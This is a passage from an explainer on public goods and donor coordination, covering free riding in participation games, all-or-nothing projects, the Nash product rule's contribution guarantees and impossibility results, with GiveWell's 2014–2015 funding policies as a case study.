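This works for one reluctant person, but several people can't each be responsible for most of the cost. It fails on the street, for example, because no matter how two or more households divide the €1,000 for ten hours, at least one of them pays €500 or less. A household that withholds €500 loses light worth €69. One that withholds a smaller payment loses less light and still saves more than that light is worth.

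In some cases, the only plan everyone will go along with is to produce nothing. Healy shows that this happens when no single person values any unit of the good as much as it costs, as in the courtyard garden. However a plan divides the bill, anyone who is supposed to pay then gains by withholding her payment.

### What happens as the group grows

Plain replication, which enlarges a model economy by adding copies of its members with full incomes, doesn't always drive provision to zero. In the street example, one household still buys an hour of light no matter how many others move in. The efficient amount rises with each arrival, so the shortfall grows even though the amount provided stays the same.

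Healy gets a stronger result by enlarging the economy differently, dividing a fixed total income among more and more people. Each person judges her private spending relative to her own smaller income. As the number of people grows, the plans under which no one would rather withhold her payment come closer to producing none of the good. If the good still cost a substantial amount, someone would have to pay at least the average share. That payment would be a noticeable part of her income, but withholding it would hardly change the amount of the good, so she would withhold it.

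That result concerns plans that everyone is willing to pay for. In a participation game, some people may join while others free ride, so the good could survive without full participation. Konishi and Shinohara (2011), in *Voluntary Participation and the Provision of Public Goods in Large Finite Economies*, enlarge the economy in the same way and show that under many mechanisms the equilibrium amount of the good falls to zero. Their result requires that a small change in the population cause only a small change in the amount provided. A mechanism that cancels a large project when one person leaves would violate that condition.

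### A worse mechanism that more people join

An efficient mechanism gives people who stay out more of the public good for free, so a less efficient one might attract more participants. For this reason, Wakayama and Yamato (2023) find in *Comparison of the voluntary contribution and Pareto-efficient mechanisms under voluntary participation* that voluntary giving sometimes outperforms every efficient mechanism.

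They study identical people who all join with the same probability. In equilibrium, that probability makes joining and staying out equally attractive, unless everyone is certain to join. In an example from their 2019 working paper, each person has 10 units of money and would spend 3 on the good if she were alone. If two of three people have joined an efficient mechanism, the third gets a utility of 7.55 if she joins and 8.58 if she stays out, a difference of 1.03. Under voluntary giving, she gets 6.79 if she joins and 7.32 if she stays out, a difference of only 0.53.

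| People in the group | Chance that each joins an efficient mechanism | Chance that each joins voluntary giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% |
| 3 | 67% | 70% |
| 10 | 19% | 24% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 2.5% |

In groups of at least three, more people join under voluntary giving than under an efficient mechanism, but those who join give less. In the group of ten, voluntary giving produces on average only 57% as much of the good as the efficient mechanism, and people's expected utility is 7% lower.

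Voluntary giving does better only when people care about the good far more than this. In Wakayama and Yamato's calculations for a range of preferences, it produces more of the good when people would spend 90% of their income on it if they were alone and the group has at least seven members. It gives them higher utility at 90% with at least six members, and at 80% with at least eleven. Few public projects matter that much to anyone, so the finding only weakly supports preferring voluntary giving in practice.

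Neither system works well in large groups. With the preferences in the table, the expected number of people who join an efficient mechanism is about 1.9, whether the group has 10, 100 or 500 members. In a group of 100, the chance that nobody joins is 15%, compared with about 8% under voluntary giving.

### Projects that need a minimum number of people

Street lighting is divisible, so a household that stays out loses only a little light. Other projects are all or nothing, and one departure can stop them entirely. Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal (1984) and Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson (2000) studied participation games in which the group carries out such a project only if enough people join. Shinohara (2012), in *Participation and Demand Levels for a Joint Project*, notes that both games have efficient equilibria.

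Suppose ten families each value a playground at €2,000, and it costs €9,000. The families that join will build it if it is worth the cost to them together, and they will split the bill equally. Four families wouldn't build it, because it is worth only €8,000 to them together, but five would, paying €1,800 each. If exactly five join, each gains €200 and knows that the playground won't be built if it leaves, so none of them leaves. The other five get the playground for free, so they have no reason to join. The outcome is efficient, since the playground costs less than the €20,000 it is worth to the ten families together.

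The families still have to settle which five will join, and there are 252 possible groups. Every family would rather be outside the group, where it gains €2,000, than inside, where it gains €200. Nobody joining is also an equilibrium, because one family on its own can't build anything.

If the families can't agree on who should join, each might join with some probability, as in Wakayama and Yamato's model. A family is indifferent between joining and staying out when that probability is about 11%. At least five families then join only about once in 390 attempts. If the cost falls to €8,200, the minimum is still five families and each member of a group of five now gains €360, but the playground is built only 2.5% of the time.

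Dixit and Olson found the same problem in simulations. According to Healy's (2007) slides, *Equilibrium Participation in Public Good Economies*, the chance of an efficient outcome in their model falls as the group grows. Saijo and Yamato report that Dixit and Olson also found that very small transaction costs can undermine the efficient equilibrium. In the playground example, a family would stay away if taking part meant a series of meetings it would pay more than €200 to avoid.

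Shinohara shows that efficient equilibria also exist when people need different amounts of the good. His example is a road from a large city to three towns, A, B and C, in that order along the route. Town A needs only the first segment, B needs the first two and C needs all three. Suppose each segment costs €3 million and a connection is worth €4 million to each town. If all three join and pay €3 million each, they can build the whole road.

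None of the three towns can now leave without losing its own connection. Without C, the other two would stop the road at B. Without B, the road would be worth building only as far as A. Without A, B and C would have to pay €6 million to reach B or €9 million to reach C. The shorter road would benefit only B, and the longer one would be worth only €8 million to both towns together, so they would build nothing.

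Shinohara also finds that only efficient equilibria remain if groups of people can coordinate their decisions. But his results depend on each town having a single threshold. If each town benefits at several lengths of road, there may be no efficient equilibrium. A town that leaves may then lose only part of its benefit, which brings it closer to the position of a household on the street.

### What people do in experiments

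Timothy Cason, Saijo and Yamato tested a participation game in the United States and Japan in an experiment published in 2002. They put people in pairs and changed the pairings every round. Each person decided whether to take part and learned what her partner had decided. Those who took part then chose how much to give. The theory predicts that free riding will persist, but cooperation emerged in this experiment and in a 2004 experiment that the three ran with Yokotani. Saijo and Yamato attribute the cooperation to spite, a willingness to lose money to make someone else lose too.

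In Wakayama and Yamato's two-person example, Anna can spite Bruno with little loss to herself. If Bruno stays out of voluntary giving, Anna does best by giving 3 of her 10 units, which leaves her with a utility of 5.43 and Bruno with 6.97. If she gives only 2.2, her utility falls slightly, to 5.34, but his falls to 6.35. He would have had 6.39 if he had joined, so he should join if he expects her to react this way. Standard theory rules out this reaction because it assumes that Anna will always give the amount that is best for her.

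In the 2002 experiment, the Japanese participants were more likely than the Americans to act spitefully in the early rounds, and they eventually contributed more efficiently. Spite is more likely to encourage contributions in pairs, as in this experiment, than in large groups. In a large group, someone who gives less to punish an outsider also hurts everyone who joined, and her smaller contribution has little effect on the outsider.

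Experiments on all-or-nothing projects are less encouraging. Hong and Lim tested Dixit and Olson's model in 2016. Wakayama and Yamato report that the results supported the model's predictions, including that people are less likely to join as the group grows.

A newer experiment, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, compares the two mechanisms for deciding on a yes-or-no project when participants know one another's payoffs. The pivotal mechanism, a form of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, should in theory lead people to choose the project exactly when its total value exceeds its cost. In the experiment, voluntary giving did better on efficiency, total surplus and individual rationality. Individual rationality matters for participation because people who expect a mechanism to leave them worse off have a reason to avoid it even when they can't free ride.

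## How does the Nash product rule reward every extra contribution?

Contribution incentive-compatibility is too weak to keep the households on the street from leaving, but it is enough for taxpayers who sign the Italian form and for donors with a fixed charity budget. Equal splitting satisfies it but is inefficient, and the utilitarian rule is efficient but violates it. Brandl and colleagues proved that the Nash product rule is both efficient and contribution incentive-compatible.

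### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

The rule chooses the distribution δ that maximises the product of everyone's utilities, each raised to the power of that person's contribution. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so this is the same as maximising

C₁ log u₁(δ) + C₂ log u₂(δ) + … + Cₙ log uₙ(δ).

The Nash product rule comes from John Nash's 1950 solution for how two people should divide the gains from a bargain. Doubling someone's utility from 1 to 2 raises the product by the same factor as doubling it from 2 to 4, so a euro counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. If any contributor's utility is zero, the product is zero, so the rule never leaves a contributor with nothing.

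In the five-person example, person 1 accepts a and c, person 2 accepts a and d, person 3 accepts b and c, person 4 accepts b and d, and person 5 accepts only a. Each pays €1. The Nash product rule gives €3 to a and €2 to b.

| Distribution | Utilities of persons 1 to 5 | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b + c + d | 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 12 | 72 |
| 2.5a + 2.5b | 2.5 each | 12.5 | 97.7 |
| 3a + 2b | 3, 3, 2, 2, 3 | 13 | 108 |
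| 5a | 5, 5, 0, 0, 5 | 15 | 0 |

The result is always Pareto efficient, because a change that helped one contributor and hurt none would raise the product. Several distributions can tie for the highest product, but each contributor gets the same utility from all of them.

The exponents weight each person by her contribution, so if Anna pays €10 for the library and Bruno €190 for the park, each project gets what its supporter paid. One person who pays €2 also has the same weight as two people with the same preferences who pay €1 each. So nobody can gain by signing up relatives for a cent each, which worked when everyone had an equal vote, or by routing a group's money through one member, which worked under the weighted egalitarian rule.

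### What each person gains by joining

If person 3 stays out, the rule divides the other four euros into €2.67 (8/3) for a and €1.33 (4/3) for d. She accepts neither, so her utility is zero. If she pays her euro, b receives €2 and her utility is 2.

The second euro belongs to person 4, who accepts b and d. While person 3 is absent, person 4's money is better spent on d, because person 2 also accepts d. Once person 3 contributes, persons 3 and 4 can fund b together, and the part of person 2's euro that had been going to d goes to a instead.

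| Person | Utility if she stays out | Utility if she pays €1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 3 | 1 to 3 |

Person 5's figures are ranges because, without her, 2a + 2b and 2c + 2d tie under the rule, and she accepts only a. Even if the tie is broken in her favor, she gains a full euro's worth by joining. Persons 1 and 2 each gain exactly what they pay when they join, whereas they gained only 50 cents' worth under the egalitarian rule.

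Contribution incentive-compatibility applies to every cent person 3 pays, not just to her total. Her first cent adds about four cents to b, because it also moves some of person 4's money there. By the time she has paid 50 cents, all of person 4's euro has moved to b, which now has €1.50. After that, each cent she pays adds exactly one cent.

### Where each person's money goes

The rule produces only a total for each project, but those totals determine a natural way to attribute the money to individuals. Suppose the mechanism puts a little more into project x. Person *i*'s log utility then rises at the rate uᵢ(x) / uᵢ(δ), so the weighted sum rises at the rate

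s(x) = Σᵢ Cᵢ · uᵢ(x) / uᵢ(δ).

At the best distribution, every funded project must have the same rate s(x). Otherwise the mechanism could raise the sum by moving money from a project with a lower rate to one with a higher rate. For the same reason, no unfunded project can have a higher rate than the funded ones.

Multiplying s(x) by δ(x) and summing over all projects gives the common rate, λ. The sum equals λ times the pool. It also equals the total of the contributions Cᵢ, because δ(x) · uᵢ(x) summed over the projects is uᵢ(δ), which cancels and leaves Cᵢ for each person. The contributions add up to the pool, so λ = 1.

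We can check this in the example. Three people, each with a utility of 3, accept a, so s(a) = 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1. Two people, each with a utility of 2, accept b, so s(b) = 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. For c and d the rate is 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, and neither gets any money.

Now attribute to person *i* this part of the spending on project x:

δᵢ(x) = Cᵢ · δ(x) · uᵢ(x) / uᵢ(δ).

Her parts across all projects add up to Cᵢ. Everyone's parts for project x add up to δ(x), because s(x) = 1 wherever money is spent. None of her money goes to a project she rejects, because uᵢ(x) is then zero. The distribution is therefore decomposable.

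The formula divides each person's money in proportion to the utility she gets from each project. In the earlier example where Bruno valued the park three times as much as the library, the library received €150 and the park €50. Each project gave him 150 of his 300 units of utility, so half of his €100 goes to each. He can calculate this split from the announced totals and his own preferences, so a coordination service that never handles the money needs to publish only the totals.

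The same rates protect groups whose members only partly agree. If *k* people pay €1 each and all accept project x, then s(x) ≤ 1 implies that the reciprocals of their utilities add up to at most 1, so their average utility is at least *k*. Moulin calls this average fair share. For example, persons 1, 2 and 5 all accept a, and their average utility is exactly 3. Decomposability alone would guarantee only that a, c and d together receive the three euros these people paid, which might leave each of them with much less than 3.

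### Why an extra euro adds at least a euro

Decomposability alone doesn't guarantee that a contributor gets at least as much value as she contributes. Brandl and colleagues prove that she does under the Nash product rule, using a longer argument based on a technique Fedor Nazarov suggested. They tried to derive the result directly from the first-order conditions but couldn't.

Let |C| denote the size of the pool and U a person's scaled utility, which is her utility divided by |C|. With approval preferences, U is the share of the pool that goes to projects she accepts, so (1 − U) · |C| is the money that goes to projects she rejects. If the money going to rejected projects never rises as she pays more, every extra euro in the pool goes to projects she accepts. This amount falls from €4 to €3 when person 3 joins, and for person 1 it is €2 whether or not she joins.

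U never falls, because giving someone more weight in a sum cannot make the outcome that maximizes the sum worse for her, much as in the theorem about turning out to vote. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preference Domains* (2024) notes that this kind of participation guarantee follows directly from the rule's definition for any non-negative utilities. But to guarantee a full euro's worth, the share has to rise fast enough.

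Suppose she pays a tiny extra amount dC. The proof finds a lower limit on the rise in U as follows.

1. Consider one possible response, which increases the money for every project she accepts by a small fraction t and cuts all other projects by whatever common fraction pays for it. Her utility rises by the fraction t, so her extra weight makes this response worth t · dC to the weighted sum.
2. The response also has a cost, because it moves away from the distribution that was best at the old weights. Near a maximum the ground is almost flat, so the cost grows only with the square of t. It is at most ½ · |C| · U/(1 − U) · t².
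3. Choosing the best t gives a net improvement of at least ½ · (1 − U)/(U · |C|) · (dC)².
4. The rule picks the best response of all, so it improves the sum by at least this much. For any direction of change, the benefit grows in proportion to the size of the step and the cost with its square, so at the best step the cost is half the benefit. The benefit is therefore at least twice the figure in step 3.
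5. That benefit comes only from her extra weight, and equals dC times the fractional rise in her utility share, dU/U. Cancelling the common terms leaves

dU/dC ≥ (1 − U) / |C|.

A person whose projects get little of the pool therefore sees their share rise quickly, and the required rise shrinks as the share approaches 100%. Adding up these rises from the moment she starts paying (that is, integrating) gives

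(1 − U after) / (1 − U before) ≤ (pool before) / (pool after).

Multiplying out, we find that the projects she rejects receive no more money after she pays than before, so her utility rises by at least the amount of her contribution.

The argument starts from a contribution of zero, but it also applies to later increases. Raising a payment from €60 to €100 has the same effect as adding a second person with identical preferences who pays €40.

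When a contributor likes some acceptable projects more than others, U can exceed 1. Each euro in the pool is then worth more than one unit to her on average, and since U cannot fall, the next euro also brings her at least one unit. This guarantee is still measured against money given to her least-preferred acceptable project. No efficient mechanism can always match what her favourite project would give her.

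If Italy let taxpayers list several organisations and used this rule, a signer who listed five could be sure that her signature would raise their combined funding by at least the full amount she designated, but not that any particular one of them would gain.

The theorem assumes that people report their preferences truthfully. Someone can sometimes do better by hiding her support for a popular project, although *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* proves that lying can at most double her utility. A project can even receive less money when one more person approves of it.

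### Reaching the result by spending and revising

A group can find the distribution without solving the maximisation problem directly. It starts by dividing the pool in any way that gives every project something. In each round, every contributor divides her own contribution in proportion to the utility she gets from each project under the current totals. These contributions set the totals for the next round.

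In the five-person example, suppose each project starts with €1.25. Each person then gets the same utility from every project she accepts, so in the first round she splits her euro equally among them. The totals are now €2 for a and €1 for each of the others. Person 1 gets two-thirds of her utility from a and one-third from c, so in the second round she divides her euro in those proportions. Person 2 does the same with a and d. Persons 3 and 4 still split their euros equally, and person 5 still gives everything to a.

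| Round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2.61 | 1.32 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 1.71 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 2.97 | 1.95 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Limit | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The second-round figures happen to match those from random priority, but here people keep revising, and the waste gradually disappears. The group can also stop early without asking anyone to fund a project she rejects, because every round's totals are decomposable. Every project has to start with some money, because one that starts with none gives nobody any utility and so never attracts money.

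Thomas Cover proved in 1984, in work on investment, that this procedure approaches the highest possible product. In his problem, stocks correspond to projects, possible states of the market to people, and the probability of each state to a person's contribution. Maximising the expected logarithm of an investor's return is then the same problem. Brandl and colleagues give a shorter proof for public projects. They show that the product of utilities never falls from one round to the next, and that the totals can settle only where another round would leave them unchanged, which is where the first-order conditions hold.

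How quickly this happens was an open question for almost forty years. Kroer and Peters (2025), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, show that after t revisions of an equal split, the weighted sum of logarithms is within B · ln(m) / t of its maximum, where B is the pool and m is the number of projects. Renbo Zhao had independently found the same bound in 2023. For the tenth round above, the bound guarantees only that the geometric mean of the five utilities is within about 15% of the best possible, but the actual shortfall is 1.6%.

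A computer can approximate the Nash product rule's split to any precision, and rounding to the cent is enough for money, but the exact amounts can't always be written as fractions. Suppose four people pay €1 each, and the projects they accept are a and b, a and c, b and c, and c alone. The rule gives a and b (7 − √17)/4 euros each, or about €0.72, and c gets the remaining €2.56.

### A personal price for every project

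The Nash product rule also produces a Lindahl equilibrium, in which each person faces her own prices and everyone wants the same allocation at those prices. Here the pool is fixed, each person's budget is her contribution, and she has a separate price for each project. Her price for project x is Cᵢ · uᵢ(x) / uᵢ(δ), which is her term in s(x).

In the five-person example, person 3 pays 50 cents for each euro that goes to b or c, so her €1 buys €2 for b. Person 1 pays 33 cents for each euro that goes to a or c and can buy €3 for a. A person pays nothing for projects she rejects. Each person's prices are proportional to what the projects are worth to her, so she can't do better with her budget than 3a + 2b. The supporters of b together pay a euro for each euro it receives. The supporters of c would together pay only 83 cents, so c gets nothing.

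Brandon Fain, Ashish Goel and Kamesh Munagala proved in 2016 that the two ideas coincide when utilities are linear and projects can absorb any amount. Under this equilibrium, contributors stay in the pool only if, unlike the households on the street, they have no better use for their money.

Duncan Foley showed in 1970 that a Lindahl equilibrium lies in the *core*, which means that no group can take back its own money and spend it in a way that all its members prefer. This guarantee assumes that a group that leaves loses everything the others fund, but with public projects the group still benefits from what the others fund. For example, if persons 1 and 3 leave together and put their €2 into c, the rule would divide the remaining €3 equally between a and d. Person 1 would then have €3.50 going to projects she accepts instead of €3, and person 3 would still have €2. The theorem on contributions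 considers one person's payment at a time, so it doesn't rule out agreements like this.

### Projects that can only use so much

A small charity may be able to use only a limited amount of money, which donors call its room for more funding. Kroer and Peters show that simply adding such limits to the Nash product rule can spoil it. In a version of their example, Anna, Bruno and Carla each pay €200. Anna and Bruno both accept a clinic that can use at most €300. Anna also accepts the library and Bruno the gym, while Carla accepts only the park.

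Giving €300 to the clinic and €300 to the park now yields the highest product of utilities. Anna and Bruno together paid €400, but only €300 goes to projects that either of them accepts, so the distribution isn't decomposable. A Lindahl equilibrium gives the clinic €300, the library and the gym €50 each, and the park €200.

Economists knew that such equilibria existed under somewhat different assumptions, but not how to compute them efficiently. The usual calculation for the Nash product rule uses only each project's total. Kroer and Peters use one that also tracks how much each person pays towards each project. Without limits, it gives the same distribution as the usual calculation, and the revision procedure is mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, applied to it. With limits, it still gives a Lindahl equilibrium. They ran it on data from real participatory budgeting votes and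 found that it could handle large ones.

Even so, contributors are no longer guaranteed that each euro they give adds a euro to projects they accept. Suppose Carla is not involved, and Anna and Bruno both like the clinic very slightly more than their other project. If Anna is alone in the pool, her €200 goes to the clinic. When Bruno joins with his €200, the equilibrium gives €300 to the clinic and €50 each to the library and the gym. The projects he accepts now receive €350, only €150 more than before he joined. If he had stayed out and given €100 each to the clinic and the gym himself, those projects would have received €400.

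No other efficient mechanism would solve this. Each donor would contribute €200 to the clinic if alone, so when both join, each would need about €400 to go to projects they find acceptable. The pool is only €400 and the clinic is the only project they share, so all of the money would have to go to the clinic, which can use only €300.

### Is it the only rule that works?

Many rules maximise a sum of the form C₁ f(u₁) + … + Cₙ f(uₙ), where f is an increasing function. The Nash product rule takes f to be the logarithm, and the utilitarian rule uses utility itself. The two rules give very different results when nine people accept only a, one accepts only b, and each pays €1.

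| The rule maximises the sum of | a receives | b receives |
|---|---|---|
| utilities | €10.00 | €0.00 |
| square roots of utilities | €9.88 | €0.12 |
| logarithms of utilities | €9.00 | €1.00 |
| −1/utility | €7.50 | €2.50 |

Only the logarithm returns to each side what it paid. Anna Bogomolnaia, Hervé Moulin and Richard Stong proved more generally in 2002 that, within this family, only the Nash product rule satisfies *unanimous fair share*, which requires that at least the combined contribution of people with identical preferences go to projects they accept.

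Suppose one group pays A and wants only a, while the other pays B and wants only b. Unanimous fair share requires the rule to give exactly A to a and B to b. For that split to maximize the sum, moving a euro between the projects must not raise it, so A · f′(A) = B · f′(B). This has to hold for all amounts A and B, so x · f′(x) is constant, and f must be a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant. Because contribution incentive-compatibility implies unanimous fair share, no other rule in the family can be contribution incentive-compatible, though many of the others satisfy strict participation.

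Ani Guerdjikova and Klaus Nehring found another characterisation in 2014 while studying how much weight to give to different experts. It applies to approval preferences and doesn't assume that the rule maximises a sum. Brandl, Brandt, Peters and Stricker list Guerdjikova and Nehring's conditions in the slides *Distribution Rules under Dichotomous Preferences*. Besides continuity and a technical condition on ties, they are:

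- **Reinforcement:** if two separate pools would be divided in the same proportions, merging them doesn't change those proportions.
- **Dominance:** a project gets nothing if another project has all of its supporters and more.
- **Exclusion:** deleting a project that gets nothing doesn't change the result.
- **Proportionality:** if everyone accepts just one project, each person's money goes to the one she accepts.

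The Nash product rule is the only rule that meets all of these conditions. Proportionality follows from contribution incentive-compatibility, but a contributor has no obvious reason to care about reinforcement, since a rule could violate it and still reward every extra euro.

With three projects and approval preferences, efficiency and contribution incentive-compatibility are not enough to single out the Nash product rule. The conditional utilitarian rule also always rewards contributions, and Moulin reports that it becomes inefficient only when there are more than three projects and more than four people. In the example with the square root of 17, it gives 50 cents each to a and b and €3 to c, which is also efficient.

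For larger numbers of projects, Brandl and colleagues know of no other mechanism with both properties. They think it plausible that none exists but could not prove it. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division*, from May 2026, cites Guerdjikova and Nehring's result as the characterisation of the rule, so the question still appears to be open.

Decomposability is too weak to replace contribution incentive-compatibility. A distribution's efficiency depends only on which projects get money, not on how much each gets. A mechanism could therefore find the projects that the Nash product rule funds and let each person give her whole contribution to her favourite among them. The result would be efficient and decomposable, but the amount each project gets would often differ from its amount under the Nash product rule.

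### Evidence from real contributors

Brandl and colleagues report no field or laboratory test of the rule, though they say they would like to see someone use it. The experiments in the two more recent papers are computational. Kroer and Peters measured how fast their method runs, and *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* simulated voters to see how often they could gain by lying.

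An experiment with real money would have to test whether people believe the guarantee. Someone who names a single charity can see where her money went. A contributor to a Nash pool can also see which projects her euro is attributed to, but to see what she gained by contributing, she would have to compare the announced distribution with the one that would have resulted without her, which she never sees.

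## What if contributors can fund their favourite project on their own?

The Nash product rule guarantees a contributor only the value her money would have at her least-preferred acceptable project, so a donor who much prefers one charity may do better by giving to it directly.

Brandl and colleagues point out that people can usually give directly to charities, but that direct giving is less feasible for neighbours sharing the cost of a courtyard. According to *Coordinating Charitable Donations with Leontief Preferences* (2023), the Nash product rule gives people a reason to contribute their whole budget "even when attractive outside options are available". This is true only if the outside option is worth at most one unit per euro.

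The natural remedy is to value each donor's money instead by what it would be worth to her if spent on her favourite project. Both ways of doing this are incompatible with efficiency.

### Two donors and a compromise

Anna and Bruno each have €1 to give to charity. A euro for the animal shelter is worth 1.5 to Anna and nothing to Bruno. A euro for the hospice is worth 1.5 to Bruno and nothing to Anna. A euro for the food bank is worth 1 to each of them. The table shows Anna's utility first, then Bruno's.

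| | Bruno gives to the food bank | Bruno gives to the hospice |
|---|---|---|
| Anna gives to the food bank | 2, 2 | 1, 2.5 |
| Anna gives to the shelter | 2.5, 1 | 1.5, 1.5 |

Anna gains half a unit by choosing the shelter, whatever Bruno does, and Bruno likewise gains half a unit by choosing the hospice. They end up with 1.5 each when they could have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the courtyard garden, except that here Anna and Bruno free ride on each other even though they both give away everything they set aside for charity.

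*Strong decomposability* requires that each donor's money go only to her favourite projects. In this case it allows only one distribution, €1 for the shelter and €1 for the hospice, but both donors would prefer €2 for the food bank. Therefore, no efficient mechanism can restrict every donor's money to her favourites.

A weaker requirement would let the mechanism spend Anna's euro on the food bank as long as this leaves her at least as well off as giving it to the shelter. At first sight, the Nash product rule meets this requirement. It gives both euros to the food bank, which is worth 2 to Anna. If she stayed out, the rule would send Bruno's euro to the hospice, and she would give her own to the shelter, which is worth only 1.5 to her.

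But Anna can also join with part of her money. Once she has put 50 cents into the pool, the rule has moved all of Bruno's euro to the food bank, which then has €1.50. Her other 50 cents would add only 0.5 to her utility at the food bank, compared with 0.75 at the shelter. She therefore does best by splitting her euro evenly between the pool and the shelter, which gives her a total utility of 2.25.

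Bruno can reason the same way. Under the Nash product rule, each person's best payment in this example is half of what the other pays, so if they keep adjusting, the pool shrinks towards zero and they are back at 1.5 each.

### Three donors and too little money

*Strong contribution incentive-compatibility* rules out this kind of holding back. It requires that each extra euro a contributor gives to the mechanism raise her utility by at least as much as giving that euro directly to her favourite project would. Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient mechanism always satisfies this condition when there are at least three contributors and four projects. *Collective Choice from the Probability Simplex with Application to Donor Coordination* (Greger, 2024) gives a version with the numbers used here.

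Carla joins Anna and Bruno with €1, and her favourite charity is a choir. Each euro given to someone's favourite is now worth 1.75 to that person and nothing to the other two, while each euro given to the food bank is still worth 1 to everyone.

An efficient mechanism can fund at most one of the three favourites. If two of them had money and a cent were moved from each to the food bank, each supporter would lose 1.75 cents' worth of utility, but everyone would gain 2 cents' worth. The contradiction then follows in four steps.

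1. When all three donors pay, at least two favourites get nothing. Suppose the choir is one of them, so all of Carla's utility comes from the food bank.
2. Before Carla joined, either the shelter or the hospice got nothing. Suppose it was the hospice. Bruno's euro had to bring him at least 1.75, and only the food bank could provide it, so the food bank had at least €1.75.
3. Carla therefore had a utility of at least 1.75 before she paid anything. Her euro must add another 1.75, which makes 3.5.
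4. The food bank would need €3.50, and the pool is €3.

If different favourites get nothing, the same steps work with the names changed.

The Nash product rule gives all €3 to the food bank, so each donor has a utility of 3. But the food bank would still get €2 without Carla, so if she gives her euro to the choir herself, her utility is 2 + 1.75 = 3.75. She could get the same result by staying in the pool and claiming to accept only the choir, because the rule would then give €1 to the choir and €2 to the food bank. Anna and Bruno have the same incentive, and if all three act on it, each ends up with a utility of 1.75 instead of 3.

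With three donors, the contradiction arises only if a favourite is worth more than 1.5, because twice that value has to exceed the pool of 3. In larger groups, it arises with much less disagreement. By the same argument, with *n* donors the food bank would need *n* − 1 times the value of a favourite, from a pool of *n*. With 11 donors, it's enough for each to value her favourite at slightly more than 1.1, and with 101 donors, at slightly more than 1.01. When more people pay for the compromise, a newcomer gets more of it for free, so it's harder to offer her anything extra for her own euro.

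None of this applies to approval preferences. If a contributor values all her acceptable projects equally, every one of them is a favourite, so the stronger guarantees are the same as the ordinary ones.

### A guarantee in between

Brandl and colleagues conjecture that the Nash product rule satisfies a condition between the ordinary guarantee and the impossible one. Under the conjecture, an extra euro is worth at least as much to a contributor as a euro divided between projects in the same proportions as the rule divides her money. If δᵢ(x) is the part of her contribution Cᵢ attributed to project x, an extra payment of ε must raise her utility by at least

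ε · Σₓ uᵢ(x) · δᵢ(x) / Cᵢ.

In the earlier example, Bruno valued the park three times as much as the library, and the rule attributed half of his €100 to each. Under the conjecture, his next euro would have to be worth at least ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2 to him, compared with 1 under the ordinary guarantee and 3 under the strong one. The rule does better than the conjecture requires here, because his entire next euro goes to the park and brings him 3.

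Computer experiments suggest that the conjecture is true, but Greger's thesis, which the Technical University of Munich accepted in March 2025, lists it as an open problem. Greger suggests that a stronger guarantee might make it easier to show what distinguishes the Nash product rule from other mechanisms.

Proving the conjecture would not help Anna, Bruno and Carla much. The rule attributes all their money to the food bank, so another euro from any of them is valued at 1 under the conjectured guarantee, just as it is under the ordinary one. The conjectured guarantee gives no extra protection to people whose money all goes to a compromise, and these people have the most to gain by giving directly.

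### Waiting for the other donor

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, ran into a related conflict in 2014. Its *Donor coordination and the "giver's dilemma"* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who are each willing to fill a charity's entire funding gap. If either learns that the other will do it, they would rather give their own money to something else, so each has a reason to hide their plans and wait. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Philanthropic coordination* points out that if both guess that the other will pay, the charity they both like best can end up with nothing.

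Unlike the food bank, this charity is both donors' first choice. But it can use only a limited amount of money, so each donor would most like the other to fill the funding gap. The second-choice charities then have the same role as the shelter and the hospice.

GiveWell's difficulty was that one donor was far larger than the rest. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was expected to give GiveWell's recommended charities slightly more in 2014 than all individual donors combined. If Good Ventures filled whatever funding gaps remained after everyone else had given, an individual's gift to a charity would only reduce the foundation's grant to it.

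GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) compares this policy, which it calls "funging", with matching individual gifts dollar for dollar and with "splitting", in which Good Ventures commits to a fair share of each gap whatever others do. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali* (2016), Ali, an economist, suggests combining splitting with funging. Good Ventures would pay half of the gap first and then cover part of any shortfall.

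Suppose a charity can use $10 million. The table shows its total income under each policy, in millions of dollars.

| Good Ventures' policy | Individuals give 2 | Individuals give 3 | Effect of their extra million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then fill the gap | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Match every dollar | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Commit to half in advance | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| Half in advance, then half of the shortfall | 8.5 | 9 | 0.5 |
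| Half in advance, then top up to 80% | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Filling the gap gets the charity all the money it can use, but it rewards individuals for waiting or giving elsewhere. Matching rewards them for giving, but it lets them decide how much Good Ventures spends and where. Splitting gives them exactly the one-for-one return of contribution incentive-compatibility, and waiting won't make Good Ventures give more because its grant doesn't depend on what they do. However, the charity may not get all the money it can use, and individuals can still wait for one another to provide the other half.

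Ali's two compromises affect incentives differently. If Good Ventures covers half of the shortfall, each dollar from individuals adds 50 cents. If it tops the total up to 80%, the first $3 million from individuals adds nothing, and each dollar after that adds a full dollar. A donor would then have to guess how much everyone else will give to judge whether her own gift matters.

GiveWell chose splitting for 2015, except for the funding gaps it considered most important. It recommended that Good Ventures fill these completely, for $24.9 million, because it cared more about getting them funded than about other donors' incentives. It also added up all the gaps it considered good options for individuals, including the most important ones. Half of that sum was about $44.4 million. GiveWell recommended this amount as the total for the year because it was larger than the $24.9 million.

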